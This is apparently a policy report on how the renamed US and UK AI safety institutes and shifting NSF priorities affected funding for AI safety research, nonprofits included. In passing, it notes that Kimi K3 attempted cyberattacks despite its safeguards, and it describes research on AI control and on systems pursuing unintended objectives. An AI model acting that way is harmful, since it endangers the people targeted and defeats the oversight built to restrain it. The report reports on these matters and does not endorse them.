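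A Commerce official gave Mitchell (2026) a milder account, reported in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*. The official said that the department picked someone else while Burns was still being brought on board, and that it thanked him for his willingness to serve. The official did not explain the change. The Post's explanation fits the timing and the wider dispute better, but it rests on unnamed sources.

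Burns' replacement was Chris Fall, a Commerce Department adviser who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term. He resigned on 20 July. Commerce officials said they had always meant his appointment to be temporary (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). Arvind Raman, who had become director of NIST only three weeks earlier, took over as acting head. The department expected to name a permanent director "in the coming weeks" (Axios, 2026, *Trump AI security agency head resigns*), but had not done so by 8 November.

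Fall had not been central to the administration's AI decisions. That summer the government restricted exports of Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and delayed and then approved OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Transformer says CAISI was only peripherally involved. CAISI seems to have tested the Anthropic model days before the company took it offline, but the outcome depended largely on a contest among White House advisers, cabinet members and business leaders.

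### The halt to public reports

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order that gave much of the government's testing of AI's cyberattack capabilities to other agencies. The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency were to develop a classified process for measuring what advanced models can do, and to decide which models it covered. The NSA's director would decide when to share the results with developers and researchers.

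A week later, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while the government carried out the order. The officials worried that people could use advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. Some of their colleagues thought the order had given a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

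The security argument has some merit, since a detailed report on how a model helps with an attack could help an attacker. But CAISI could have left out dangerous details and still published its overall findings. Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, asked the White House on 26 June to let CAISI publish as much as possible. In *CAISI Letter*, Budd (2026) supported the NSA's role but argued that open findings help outside researchers and warn businesses about unsafe Chinese models.

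The halt was less complete than some reports suggest. NIST lists several publications from after November, when ABC News wrote that the body "has stopped publishing its research". They include assessments of three Chinese models: GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 from Z.ai, and Kimi K3 from Moonshot, which the body assessed jointly with UK AISI. The joint team found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks.

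CAISI had already published little about American models. All the evaluations of particular models that NIST lists from after the rename are of Chinese systems. In 2024, US AISI and UK AISI had jointly published results from pre-release tests of American models. The public can still learn something from company documents, but those for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable credit UK AISI, not CAISI, with finding vulnerabilities.

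Even the reports on Chinese models became narrower. Under the AI Action Plan, CAISI was supposed to study whether these models repeat Communist Party talking points and, as appropriate, publish the results. Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, complained in August that CAISI had stopped publishing these results. He also asked Lutnick to explain the loss of two directors and the missing web page (Khanna, 2026).

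### From CAISI to CAISSI

The second change of name followed Trump's declaration on 29 September 2026 that "super intelligence" was the executive branch's preferred term for AI, and had little to do with the body itself. He chose the term because "artificial" made the technology sound fake. *Trump and CEOs try to shed AI's toxic branding* (Lawler, 2026) reports that he and several technology executives also hoped to escape the public's hostility to AI and data centres. In a poll that week, 53% of respondents preferred "artificial intelligence" and 9% the new term.

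By the next day NIST had retitled its general AI page, first published in 2017, as *Super intelligence*. CAISI became CAISSI around the same time. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists a mandate that is almost word for word the one Lutnick issued in June 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI".

A less visible change may matter more. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had recently asked CAISSI's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear the White House could alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others think closeness to the President could bring CAISSI more prominence and perhaps more money. The White House did not answer specific questions about the arrangement. Because the arrangement is informal, outsiders will have trouble telling whether it affects what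 CAISSI tests or reports.

### The bill to give it a basis in law

No statute sets out CAISI's responsibilities. The Commerce Department created the institute under Biden, and Lutnick rewrote its mandate with a statement. A later secretary could close it in much the same way, although Congress might object.

The AI Security and Innovation Act, a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, would write the centre into law. The House science committee approved it unanimously on 25 June 2026. The bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032 and rename the centre again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

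Obernolte called $20 million "insufficient". He proposed an amendment for $100 million but withdrew it, saying nobody yet knew how much the centre needed. Transformer reports that a House procedural rule also stood in the way of more than $20 million. Brian Babin, the Texas Republican who chairs the committee, said he supported a higher figure but did not want to risk the bill's progress.

If the bill passed, a secretary who wanted to abolish the centre or drop its main duties would need Congress to change the law. Experienced researchers might also be more willing to join a body likely to outlast the current administration. But an authorisation only permits spending up to a certain level, and Congress would still have to provide the money each year. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that with $20 million the centre could do much the same work as now, a little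 better.

A law would give less protection against neglect. NSF cancelled grants under its Louis Stokes Alliances programme in 2025 even though the programme had a basis in law. An administration could leave the centre without a permanent director or keep its reports secret unless the law specifically prevented this. The bill does call for a study of whether the centre should leave NIST and have more authority.

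Support for the centre is unusually broad. Members of both parties back the bill, and OpenAI has asked the government to strengthen the centre. But the current Congress ends in early January 2027, and if it has not passed the bill by then, the sponsors will have to start again.

### Did the new name save the institute or weaken it?

Early in 2025 the institute looked vulnerable. The Biden administration had created it without a statute, its director had left, and Trump had revoked Biden's main executive order on AI on his first day in office. Under a new name that emphasised innovation, the institute kept its funding, added three large companies to its testing programme and received new assignments in the AI Action Plan. On this reading, dropping the word "safety" was a minor concession that let the institute keep its staff and most of its work.

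The evidence that the institute was rescued from closure is circumstantial. An official might have planned to close it, but no reporting so far establishes that. The name in a draft from late May 2025 is evidence against a rescue, because the administration was apparently willing to keep both the institute and the word "safety" only days before the announcement.

Carvao (2025), writing a month after the rename, saw it as a change of purpose, from reducing long-term risks and ensuring public accountability to putting innovation, speed and international competition first. Lutnick's statement and the later reports on Chinese models support this view. But the institute's daily work changed less than Carvao's contrast suggests, because the tests for cyber, biological and chemical risks continued.

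The loss of independence is better documented, but the rename probably did not cause it. Officials removed Burns about ten months after the rename and restricted CAISI's reports a year after it. By then, models such as Mythos had made AI testing a matter for the President's closest advisers. US AISI had never been legally independent. It answered to a cabinet secretary, so officials could have given it the same orders under its old name.

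### What the changes meant for nonprofits

US AISI was never a significant source of grants. Its $10 million budget had to cover its own staff and testing, and was smaller than a single round of UK AISI's Alignment Project. Its parent agency, NIST, did fund outside AI research, including a $6 million award to Carnegie Mellon University in 2024 for a centre on testing AI systems, but that money came from NIST as a whole and went to a university.

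The institute usually worked with outsiders through cooperative research and development agreements. Federal law allows a government laboratory to contribute staff, equipment and facilities under these agreements, but not to give money to the outside partner.

OpenMined is the clearest example of a nonprofit that gained work. It develops free software that lets organisations run computations on each other's data without sharing the data itself. In 2026 it signed a research agreement with CAISI to help make AI evaluations secure (NIST, *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations*). The software could let testers examine a company's model without seeing its trade secrets. The agreement gives OpenMined access to government testers and a public endorsement of its field, but no direct payment.

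Nonprofits lost information and stable contacts at the institute, though press coverage of its troubles names none that lost a paid contract or a place in the consortium. Small organisations cannot easily repeat a government test of an unreleased model, so they depend on published results to decide which dangers to study. Anyone who had built a relationship with CAISI's leaders in spring 2026 had to start again in the summer.

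The consortium seems to have been largely idle for some time. It has grown to more than 280 members, but NIST has published no record of its meetings or results, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*. On 29 May 2026, NIST renamed it the NIST AI Consortium and invited new members. NIST said the group would focus on measurement, innovation and adoption, and promote the use of American AI.

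Several of its six task groups still suit an AI safety nonprofit. One works on methods for evaluating AI, another on assessing its risks, and NIST is restarting a group on chemical and biological security. A fourth, run with the intelligence agencies' research arm, looks for ways to reduce misinformation, faulty reasoning and vulnerability to attack in language models. NSF cancelled grants for work against misinformation a year earlier, but this group is easier to defend politically because it studies errors in the models that intelligence analysts use.

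Consortium members now face limits on what they can say publicly. Existing members must sign an amended agreement, and NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs* allow them to describe their role in public only with a set paragraph, which says the consortium promotes "innovative and secure" AI and does not mention safety. NIST warns that it will "take appropriate action" against members who go further. Members must also send NIST the draft of any opinion article for clearance. This rule appears among questions about publicity for the consortium, so it may cover only articles that mention the group. A nonprofit that campaigns on AI policy would need to check this with NIST before signing.

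## What did the British institute's new name mean for the researchers it funds?

The British institute spent more on outside AI safety research after it dropped "safety" from its name in February 2025. It went ahead with the 20 grants it had planned under the old name, including some on misinformation and AI at work, and then opened a much larger fund for alignment research. Research on AI's wider effects on society benefited less, because neither of the institute's later funds focused on it.

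### The announcement and the official reasons

Peter Kyle, then the Technology Secretary, announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the institute would concentrate on "serious AI risks with security implications", such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. A new criminal misuse team would study such crimes with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, and the institute would work with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory. The institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

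Kyle also said, "The work of the AI Security Institute won't change," although in the same sentence he spoke of a "renewed focus". Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, said it had focused on security from the start. Ten days later, Kyle told Parliament in a written statement, *AI Security Institute* (2025), that the new name better reflected the priorities the team had "always focussed on".

On the same day, Kyle (2025) wrote to Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who chairs the House of Commons science committee. He argued that the change matched what the public expected of such a body, but cited no evidence about public opinion. He also said his department was dealing with bias through other programmes, such as the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports ways to reduce bias and discrimination. A researcher studying biased hiring software could therefore still seek support from the department,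 but had less reason to approach the institute.

For AI safety researchers, the most important passage came at the end of the letter. Kyle cited the International AI Safety Report, an expert review led by Yoshua Bengio, and wrote that risks might come not only from people who misuse AI models but "from the models themselves", and that Britain could not ignore them. This put the loss of human control over AI within the institute's security remit, which left room for alignment research. Lutnick did not include loss of control among the example risks he gave for the American institute that June.

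### The critics

Heidy Khlaaf is chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation that often criticises the AI industry. In a statement on the rename, Khlaaf worried mainly that relying on advanced models for military defence could make a country less secure, because the models have security flaws and an adversary might extract sensitive training data from them. Khlaaf welcomed signs that the British institute might investigate this but warned against "piecemeal or superficial scrutiny" that would clear such systems too early. Khlaaf also called for evaluations "insulated from industry partnerships".

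The demand for independence has become harder to dismiss since then. The British government announced a partnership with Anthropic on the day of the rename, and both Anthropic and OpenAI later backed the Alignment Project. The AI Security Institute says that the fund's rules let each funder score applications by its own criteria, and that the final decisions draw on those reviews. A company could therefore influence which safety research receives money, including research on its own products. The rules are not evidence that any company has blocked a project, but a nonprofit that criticises a funder would want to know how much that funder's scores count.

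Kyle answered in his statement to Parliament that cooperating with the leading companies lets the government test new capabilities properly. This is a serious argument for why the institute needs the companies' models, because the institute has no legal power to demand a model before release. It doesn't explain why the institute should take their money for grants.

Other observers thought the mission itself had changed. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK's AI Safety Institute Rebrands Amid Government Strategy Shift* described a move away from ethical questions and towards cyber threats. It saw an early sign of this at the Paris AI summit that week, where Britain and the United States refused to sign a declaration calling for "inclusive" and "ethical" AI. The magazine exaggerated the new emphasis on cyberattacks, since Kyle's list also included biological weapons and his letter covered dangers from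 the models themselves. But it had good reason to suspect a change, because only a few months earlier the institute had invited research on AI's effects on society.

### The grants planned under the old name

That invitation began under the Conservatives. At an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, the technology secretary Michelle Donelan promised up to £8.5 million for AI safety research (Computer Weekly's *UK government announces £8.5m in grants for AI safety research*). Labour kept the programme after winning the general election that July, and it became the Systemic Safety Grants. The institute told applicants that systemic safety research drew on work that "considers the impact of AI on people and society" (AI Security Institute's *Examples of systemic AI safety projects*).

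Applications closed on 26 November 2024, and the institute planned to award the money in February 2025, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government unveils AI safety research funding details*. Kyle changed the name that month. He could have used the new focus to justify dropping the projects on society, so these grants are a good test of his assurance.

The institute's planned grants went ahead after the name change. The AI Safety Institute's *Systemic AI Safety Fast Grants* planned for about 20 exploratory awards, and the institute announced 20 under its new name, the AI Security Institute. More than 150 outside reviewers cut over 300 applications to a shortlist of 82. An expert panel assessed the shortlist, and the institute made the final choice, funding fewer than one in 15 applicants.

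Several of the winning projects had little to do with weapons or crime. A team at Queen Mary University of London is studying the risks of AI in workplaces, and researchers at Glasgow and Edinburgh are looking at privacy and AI in wearable devices. Another project examines how AI-generated disinformation could cause public disorder during a security incident, and another is meant to develop AI agents that people can trust to judge whether information is true. In the United States, NSF began cancelling grants on misinformation that April.

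Small AI safety nonprofits gained little directly. Universities lead 17 of the 20 projects. A company and a government safety laboratory lead one each, and the Alan Turing Institute, a large research charity, leads the last. Mila, a nonprofit AI institute in Montreal, is a partner on one of the university projects.

It is less clear whether the institute carried out the second half of its original plan, which was to invite "more substantial proposals" later. Its grants page in 2025 showed the programme as closed and listed no larger successor. The 20 grants, at up to £200,000 each, cost at most £4 million, less than half of the £8.5 million ceiling. A team that had planned its grant as the first stage of a longer project would have had to find funding elsewhere to continue.

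### The Challenge Fund and the Alignment Project

The institute opened two more funds in the six months after the rename.

| | Systemic Safety Grants | Challenge Fund | Alignment Project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call opened | Autumn 2024 | 5 March 2025 | 30 July 2025 |
| Total money | Up to £8.5 million pledged | £5 million | £15 million, later £27 million |
| Usual maximum grant | £200,000 | £200,000 | £1 million |
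| Who could apply | UK-based organisations, with foreign partners | Universities and nonprofits worldwide | Universities, nonprofits and companies worldwide |
| Main subjects | Effects on infrastructure and society | Misuse, human oversight, failures of critical systems | Alignment and control |
| Awards announced | 20 | No figure on the institute's grants page | 60 |
| Nonprofits named in the announcement | Alan Turing Institute; Mila as a partner | None | LawZero |

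The Challenge Fund opened less than three weeks after Kyle's speech. The UK government's announcement, *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund*, linked the fund to the "renewed security focus" but still used the phrase "AI security and safety". Hogarth said alignment and human oversight were two of the main open questions. The institute gave priority to projects that would not happen without its support, which would favour a nonprofit with few other donors.

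With £5 million, the fund could pay for 25 projects at the maximum grant or 100 at the minimum. Applications closed on 1 August 2025, according to Contracts Finder (2025), the government's register of contracts and other opportunities. The register listed the fund as unsuitable for voluntary and community organisations, although the fund's rules allowed nonprofits to apply. This was probably a mistake in filling out the form, but a charity that relied on the register might not have applied.

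The Alignment Project was much larger, with an initial £15 million (about $20 million at recent exchange rates). Open Philanthropy, the largest charitable funder in the field, had put about $12 million into technical alignment and oversight projects the year before, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. The Alignment Project eventually gave grants to 60 projects in eight countries.

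The institute defines alignment research broadly. Dirk Bergemann of Yale, Stephen Morris of MIT and their colleagues are applying the economics of incentives and information to the control of AI systems. They also study what these systems should remember or deliberately forget. According to the AI Security Institute, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are testing a training method whose results could be easier to predict, in the hope of steering a model towards safer behaviour.

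The institute describes all this as security in the fund's list of research goals. It asks how to stop AI systems from taking actions that threaten "our collective security", even if they try to, and how to design systems that don't try (AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas*). Researchers had worked on both questions for years as AI safety, so the new name mainly changed the wording of their applications.

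The growth in British public spending is harder to measure, because the £27 million includes undisclosed sums from outside backers. Alignment research still clearly gained, since OpenAI's contribution alone was larger than the whole Challenge Fund, and the institute's staff chose to build their biggest grant programme around alignment after the rename.

### Less room for research on society

The institute's calls for research on societal harms became narrower. Through the Challenge Fund, it asked for research on how AI might disrupt financial markets, healthcare and energy grids, which the Systemic Safety Grants had also covered. It did not ask for research on how AI changes people's jobs or privacy. Social scientists could still apply, because the institute welcomed other ideas about safe and secure AI, but their proposals would have had to compete with work on its stated priorities. The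 Alignment Project was open to economists and cognitive scientists if they studied how to control or align AI systems.

Kyle's promise therefore held better for existing awards than for new funding calls. The available evidence doesn't show that the rename caused the difference. The institute may have regarded alignment as more urgent, and the first Systemic Safety Grants were still running.

The institute's own staff have kept some of this work going. They ran large experiments on how chatbots persuade people and published the results in *Science*, according to the AI Security Institute. In October 2026 the government also promised £10 million a year for related research elsewhere, on how AI will change jobs and industry (HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026)). The Treasury did not say whether outside researchers could apply for the money.

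Alignment researchers have also been disappointed, since a second round of the Alignment Project is now unlikely in 2026. The project had accepted nonprofits and companies. The institute still plans "academic" grants, but a nonprofit would need to check whether they are only for universities.

### The institute's budget

The institute's budget was £66 million in the 2025/26 financial year and is planned to be £60 million in each of the following four years, according to DSIT. Those four years add up to the £240 million that ministers gave the institute in the June 2025 Spending Review, which sets departments' budgets for several years (Civil Service World's *Spending Review*). The settlement was generous by American standards, but it cut the annual budget by 9% after 2025/26 and then held it flat for three years, during which inflation would reduce what the money could buy.

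In October 2026, shortly before the Budget on the 28th, the Chancellor, John Healey, announced an additional £120 million for the institute. The Treasury gave no timetable, but if all the money arrives within the four years, it would raise the institute's planned funding for that period by half, to £360 million. Spread evenly over the three years from April 2027, it would increase the annual budget from £60 million to £100 million.

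The funding increase followed a summer of worrying news about AI. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* links it to pressure on governments to act after security incidents during tests of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.

Nonprofits can't assume that any of the £120 million will reach them. The Treasury described it as money for testing, research and technical standards and did not mention grants. The same package included a £25 million challenge fund, but this was for "AI and cyber security innovators" and belonged to a separate cyber defence programme. An organisation working on AI-assisted hacking might qualify for that fund, but one working on alignment theory probably would not.

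Healey also announced a £100 million AI Biosecurity Lab, which OpenAI and Anthropic will support with up to £200 million in credits for using their models. The credits may be worth twice the government's investment, so Khlaaf's concern about independence is also relevant to this lab.

### Why Britain has differed from the United States

Labour has been in power throughout the period. Healey replaced Rachel Reeves as Chancellor and Kanishka Narayan replaced Feryal Clark as AI minister, but no new party took office promising to undo the last one's work. In Washington, by contrast, the Trump administration took over an institute that its opponents had created.

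The Conservatives founded the institute and promised its first grants. Labour kept it after taking power in July 2024 and awarded the grants. This is the best evidence that both main parties supported the work, but it comes from a single handover at a time when they largely agreed about AI.

The British institute also had a larger budget, so it could pay for its own staff and tests and still fund outside researchers, while its American counterpart had little to give away. The closest British equivalent to NSF and NIH is UK Research and Innovation, the main public research funder, so the good record of UK AISI's grants is little evidence of how other British research grants would fare under a hostile government.

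Kyle's wording may also have helped, because once the government had defined uncontrolled AI as a security risk, later ministers could respond to an alarming incident by giving more money to a body already responsible for that risk. This is hard to prove, since Labour might have done the same for an institute with "safety" in its name.

### What could still reverse it

A later spending review could lower the institute's budget. The 2025 review set departments' day-to-day spending only until 2028/29 and capital investment until 2029/30, according to the Henry Royce Institute's *Spending Review 2025* (2025). The institute's budget figures are plans that ministers can raise or lower, as Healey's £120 million shows.

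Britain must also hold a general election by August 2029, before the last year of the plan ends. A new government could keep the institute's staff and tests but stop its grants, which would attract less attention than closing it. Conservative support in 2024 is only a weak guide to what the party would do after several years in opposition, and it is no guide to what other parties would do.

Like its American counterpart, the institute has no statute of its own to protect it. Kyle renamed it and narrowed its stated focus in a speech, and a successor could merge it into another part of government or give it a different job in much the same way.

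The Alignment Project is also vulnerable because part of its money comes from companies and foundations that can leave when they choose. If OpenAI or Microsoft stopped contributing, the institute would have to cover the difference from its own budget or fund fewer projects, even if British policy had not changed.

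## Which AI safety research gained and which lost when priorities changed?

Research on making AI systems reliable and secure seems to have remained a priority at NSF, while most of the social sciences, on which AI governance research draws, received no new grants in 2026. All fields are competing for fewer grants, so a safety researcher who kept a current grant could still fail to win the next one. *NSF Over Billion Behind on Grants; IES Says Will Give Funds* (Quinn, 2026) reports that NSF had made about 6,200 awards by 17 September 2026, two weeks before its financial year ended, compared with more than 10,000 by that point in each year from 2021 to 2024.

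### Fewer awards from a similar budget

Congress did not cause the fall. President Trump requested $3.9 billion for NSF in fiscal 2026, less than half of what it had at the time (Axios, *Trump budget proposes big cuts to tech and science agencies*, 2025). A Senate committee proposed $9.0 billion (Congressional Research Service, *The National Science Foundation (NSF)*), and Congress settled on $8.75 billion. Trump then requested roughly the same cut again (Zhang, *Trump Proposes Deep Research Cuts, New Icebreaker for NSF*, 2026).

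| Fiscal year | President's request | Passed by Congress | New awards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $10.2 billion (Biden) | $8.8 billion | About 8,650 |
| 2026 | $3.9 billion | $8.75 billion | About 6,200 by 17 September |
| 2027 | $4.0 billion, plus $0.9 billion for an icebreaker | Temporary funding at the 2026 level until 11 December | Not yet known |

The White House held back $1 billion of NSF's 2026 budget for a programme called Grand Research Challenges, according to the American Institute of Physics, which cited *Nature*. The programme is meant to support fields such as advanced materials and AI, according to *美国NSF发放新拨款数量40年来最少* (文, 2026), a Chinese summary of the *Nature* report. Some AI researchers may therefore benefit eventually, but NSF's core grant programmes could not use the money.

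NSF also changed how it pays for grants. It used to spread the cost of many grants over several years, but staff say they can now rarely do so and must commit the full amount at the start. With $900,000 to spend this year, NSF could once have started three grants like the one in the earlier example, paying $300,000 toward each this year, but it can start only one if it has to pay in full. *The NSF is on Track for its Worst Year in Generations* (Ross, 2026) shows how this hides a fall in new research. NSF apparently spent its whole research appropriation in 2025, but the new projects it approved had budgets of only about $6 billion, over a quarter less than the year before.

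Grant winners gain some security from this change because their later instalments no longer depend on the next budget, but NSF can still terminate the award. NSF has also been paying off the remaining instalments of older grants. The nonprofit with the December 2024 award might have received its last $300,000 early, but it would then have to look for its next grant while NSF was making far fewer new awards.

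It might also wait longer for an answer. By early July 2026, NSF had made only 2,179 awards, according to AAU, compared with an average of 5,865 by that date in 2021 to 2024. It made about 3,500 more by 19 August. A large university can keep paying a researcher during such a delay more easily than a small nonprofit can.

### How far AI's priority status protected it

The administration has named AI as a priority in both of its budget requests, but it proposed cutting AI funding in the second. For 2026 it asked Congress to keep funding for AI and quantum research at current levels. NSF's *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026) proposes $655 million for AI, down 32% from $965 million in 2025. AI's share of the agency's budget would still have risen, from about 11% to 17%, because other fields combined would have lost a larger percentage of their funding. NSF warns that its AI figures may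 overlap with other programmes.

Under the president's FY 2027 budget request, NSF's computer science directorate, which ran the agency's main AI safety programme, would lose 68% of its research money. NSF as a whole would make 2,100 research grants, down from 5,800 in 2025. About 7% of proposals would succeed, according to AERA's *President's FY 2027 Budget Request Proposes Deep Cuts to Education Research*. Congress may well reject the cuts again, so these figures are better evidence of the administration's preferences than of what researchers will receive.

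### The closure of the social science directorate

NSF announced in the same request that it would close its Directorate for Social, Behavioral, and Economic Sciences in fiscal 2027, which began on 1 October 2026. It promised to move the directorate's staff elsewhere in the agency, along with the continuing grants that fit the administration's priorities, "such as in behavioral and cognitive science", but made no such promise about other grants.

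NSF started winding down the directorate before the year began. By mid-August it had made 84 new awards there, about 11% of the usual number, according to 文. Most were for work on AI, cognitive neuroscience and decision-making, and none went to sociology, political science or economics.

That month NSF published 12 calls for research worth more than $1.5 billion. COSSA's *NSF Skips SBE Funding Opportunity, Limits GRFP Eligibility* (2026) pointed out that none came from the social science directorate. McMurray's *Future remains uncertain for U.S. federal funding of behavioral, cognitive science* (2026) reported that NSF also had not replaced the directorate's departing programme officers.

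Scientists and research societies sued NSF on 9 November 2026 to save its social science directorate (Common Dreams, *Scientists Sue as Trump Administration Tries to Deliver 'Crushing Blow'*, 2026). *Trump admin sued over 'crushing blow' to science* (Raw Story, 2026) reports that they filed in Massachusetts and that the directorate provides nearly two-thirds of federal funding for basic academic research in its fields. They argue that NSF decided to close the directorate unilaterally and broke the Administrative Procedure Act (Spitalniak, *Researchers and faculty sue NSF over axing of its social science unit*, 2026).

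Like the physics teachers' surviving claims, this suit challenges a policy rather than individual terminations, so a district court can probably hear it. A win would probably keep the directorate open without requiring NSF to fund any particular proposal.

AI governance researchers have the most to lose. An economist studying whether competition leads AI companies to skimp on testing, or a political scientist studying how countries could verify an AI treaty, would normally have applied to this directorate. The few awards it made in 2026 suggest that AI was one of the better subjects for a social scientist to propose, but a study of how people make decisions with AI would fit those awards better than a study of how governments should regulate AI.

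### Safe Learning-Enabled Systems

NSF's clearest commitment to AI safety was Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, a programme it opened in February 2023 with Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, a partner foundation. NSF planned to spend $20 million over two years, on about nine awards a year, according to its *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023). Applicants could request up to $800,000 for three years, or up to $1.5 million for four. Open Philanthropy recommended a $5 million grant to NSF for the programme, a quarter of the planned total.

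NSF wanted strong evidence that AI systems would behave safely in conditions their developers had not tested. Each team had to define safety precisely for its system, identify the conditions under which it would be safe, and check the result by rigorous simulation or experiment. Teams seeking the larger grants had to experiment on a real system. The call covered methods for inspecting a model's internal logic and the problem, central to alignment research, of systems that competently pursue an unintended objective. It excluded work on defending systems against attackers.

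In October 2023 NSF announced the first 11 projects, worth $10.9 million in total. Most concerned robots, vehicles and other autonomous systems. Researchers at Princeton set out to build a monitor that watches a robot's actions and intervenes when necessary. A team at the University of Virginia planned to test self-driving software in rare but realistic situations, then improve it so that it would not fail in the same way again.

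Two projects were closer to the concerns of people who work on advanced AI. Researchers at Harvard sought mathematical assurances that generative AI systems such as ChatGPT would behave as intended. A team from UCLA and the University of Illinois worked on verifying and enforcing safety constraints in AI systems that generate sequences, such as text.

Independent nonprofits could apply to the programme, which was built for AI safety and partly funded by a charity, but none of the 11 projects in its first round went to one. The grantees were all universities, apart from a research institute belonging to Augusta University. This round took place well before NSF changed its priorities.

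At least one award seems to have survived the change. FindGrants, a commercial database that copies NSF records, lists a project, under the partnership with Open Philanthropy, that tests methods on small self-driving cars, with an apparent end date of 31 July 2027. The award's number begins with 26, which suggests NSF issued it in 2026, perhaps because a researcher had moved to another university.

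The projects at Harvard and UCLA were at greater risk because NSF later cut grants in bulk at both universities. Neither project appears in press or court accounts of those cuts, but these accounts cover only a fraction of the affected grants.

NSF has since archived the call, but it had planned awards only for 2023 and 2024, so the programme's end is not evidence of political hostility. The timing was still bad for its grantees. The three-year projects from the first round were due to finish around autumn 2026, when NSF was making fewer new awards than at any time since the early 1980s. NSF names several programmes in the AI chapter of its 2027 budget request, but no successor devoted to safety.

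### The AI Action Plan and the money behind it

US government statements became more favourable to technical safety research in July 2025, when the White House published its AI Action Plan. The White House acknowledged that developers often cannot explain why a language model produced a particular output, which makes these models hard to rely on in defence and other high-stakes work. It recommended a research programme on interpretability (understanding how a model works inside), control and robustness. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, would lead the programme with CAISI and NSF.

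In its 2026 budget request, NSF promised to support research on the "explainability and robustness" of AI-based decisions. A year later, NSF changed this to "interpretability, control and robustness", the Action Plan's three subjects.

It is harder to show that these subjects received more money. NSF gave them no budget of their own, and listed them alongside computer vision, robotics and new kinds of hardware in a programme it proposed to cut by a third. DARPA has a separate budget, so NSF's figures do not show whether the government as a whole spent more. Which agency provides the money also matters to nonprofits, because a group set up to apply for NSF grants may not be ready or willing to work for the Pentagon.

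NSF has set aside no money specifically for safety in its published spending plans for AI infrastructure. The agency wants to move the National AI Research Resource, which gives researchers access to computing power and data, beyond its pilot stage. It also plans test beds where researchers can design, evaluate and deploy AI systems, and Programmable Cloud Labs, a set of AI-enabled laboratories for trying out new technologies. Safety researchers could use some of these facilities, and computing time is valuable to anyone who tests large models, but they would still need other funding for salaries.

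Much of the remaining AI money is for using AI in other sciences. Scientific American reported that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told Congress the government would spend $5 billion on this, drawn from NSF, NASA and other agencies. New National AI Research Institutes would also focus on AI for science and on combining AI with quantum computing. A chemist who uses AI to discover materials fits these plans much better than a researcher who studies how AI systems deceive people.

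The new NSF Tech Labs programme might suit independent organisations. The NSF intends to give full-time research teams more autonomy and pay them as they reach milestones, and it expects them to work with nonprofits, universities and companies. It wants technologies that can create or transform industries, so a safety team would have to show that its methods could do that.

### Which kinds of safety research are most exposed

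Security has done best in recent awards. NSF gave eight teams up to $1.5 million each to find and fix weaknesses in open-source software, and has made its first awards under a scholarship programme that trains students in both AI and cybersecurity. It also funds a project on safe perception for robots, according to FindGrants. These awards support security and reliability in general, and only some of the work concerns advanced AI.

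| Research | Evidence from US awards and calls | Political risk |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness and security | Awards for safe robots, self-driving cars, open-source software and training | Lowest |
| Evaluation of dangerous capabilities | CAISI tests models itself and offers partners access rather than grants | Low for the subject, but little money for nonprofits |
| Alignment | Two related projects in the first round of NSF's 2023 programme, with no named successor | Moderate |
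| Governance | No new awards in political science or economics from the social science directorate by mid-August 2026 | High |
| Fairness and misinformation | Grants cancelled in 2025, and new proposals screened | Highest |

The evidence is strongest for the first and last rows. Alignment is harder to rank because it has never had much NSF money to lose and because it appears in official plans as "control" and "interpretability". The ranking would also differ in Britain, where alignment has received the largest government fund.

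A project's risk of losing funding also depends on its university, as the cuts at Harvard and UCLA showed, and on its methods. For example, a team that tests chatbots on human volunteers may need behavioural scientists, and NSF is closing the directorate that covers their field.

### Rewording proposals to fit

In spring 2025, NSF told staff to screen new proposals for topics that might not fit its changed priorities, according to the Los Angeles Times (2025), which cited *Nature*. Staff also had to check proposals against Trump's orders on DEI and NSF's own directive on misinformation research, according to ABC7 Chicago's *Illinois, Wisconsin among 16 states to sue Trump admin*.

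DEI language appeared in 34% of the grants NSF awarded in 2022 but only 9% of those in 2025, the lowest share since 2001 (Sibarium, 2026, *Share of NSF Grants With DEI Language Reaches Lowest Point Since 2001*). Applicants probably caused some of the fall by rewording their proposals. But NSF may also have rejected proposals that kept the old terms, or made fewer awards in the fields that used them most. Telling these explanations apart would require the rejected proposals, or drafts of the same project from before and after the change in priorities.

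The argument for rewording proposals is that the research can continue unchanged. According to NSF's summary, the UCLA and Illinois project was meant to reduce unexpected failures, prevent bias and discrimination, and align AI with human values. The team could drop the words about bias and present the rest as research on reliability without changing its algorithms. This need not be dishonest, because the same method can serve several purposes. A tool that detects when a model departs from its instructions would interest both people worried about losing control of AI and hospitals that want dependable software. If a keyword search might otherwise get the proposal rejected, leaving out one phrase is a small concession to keep a team employed.

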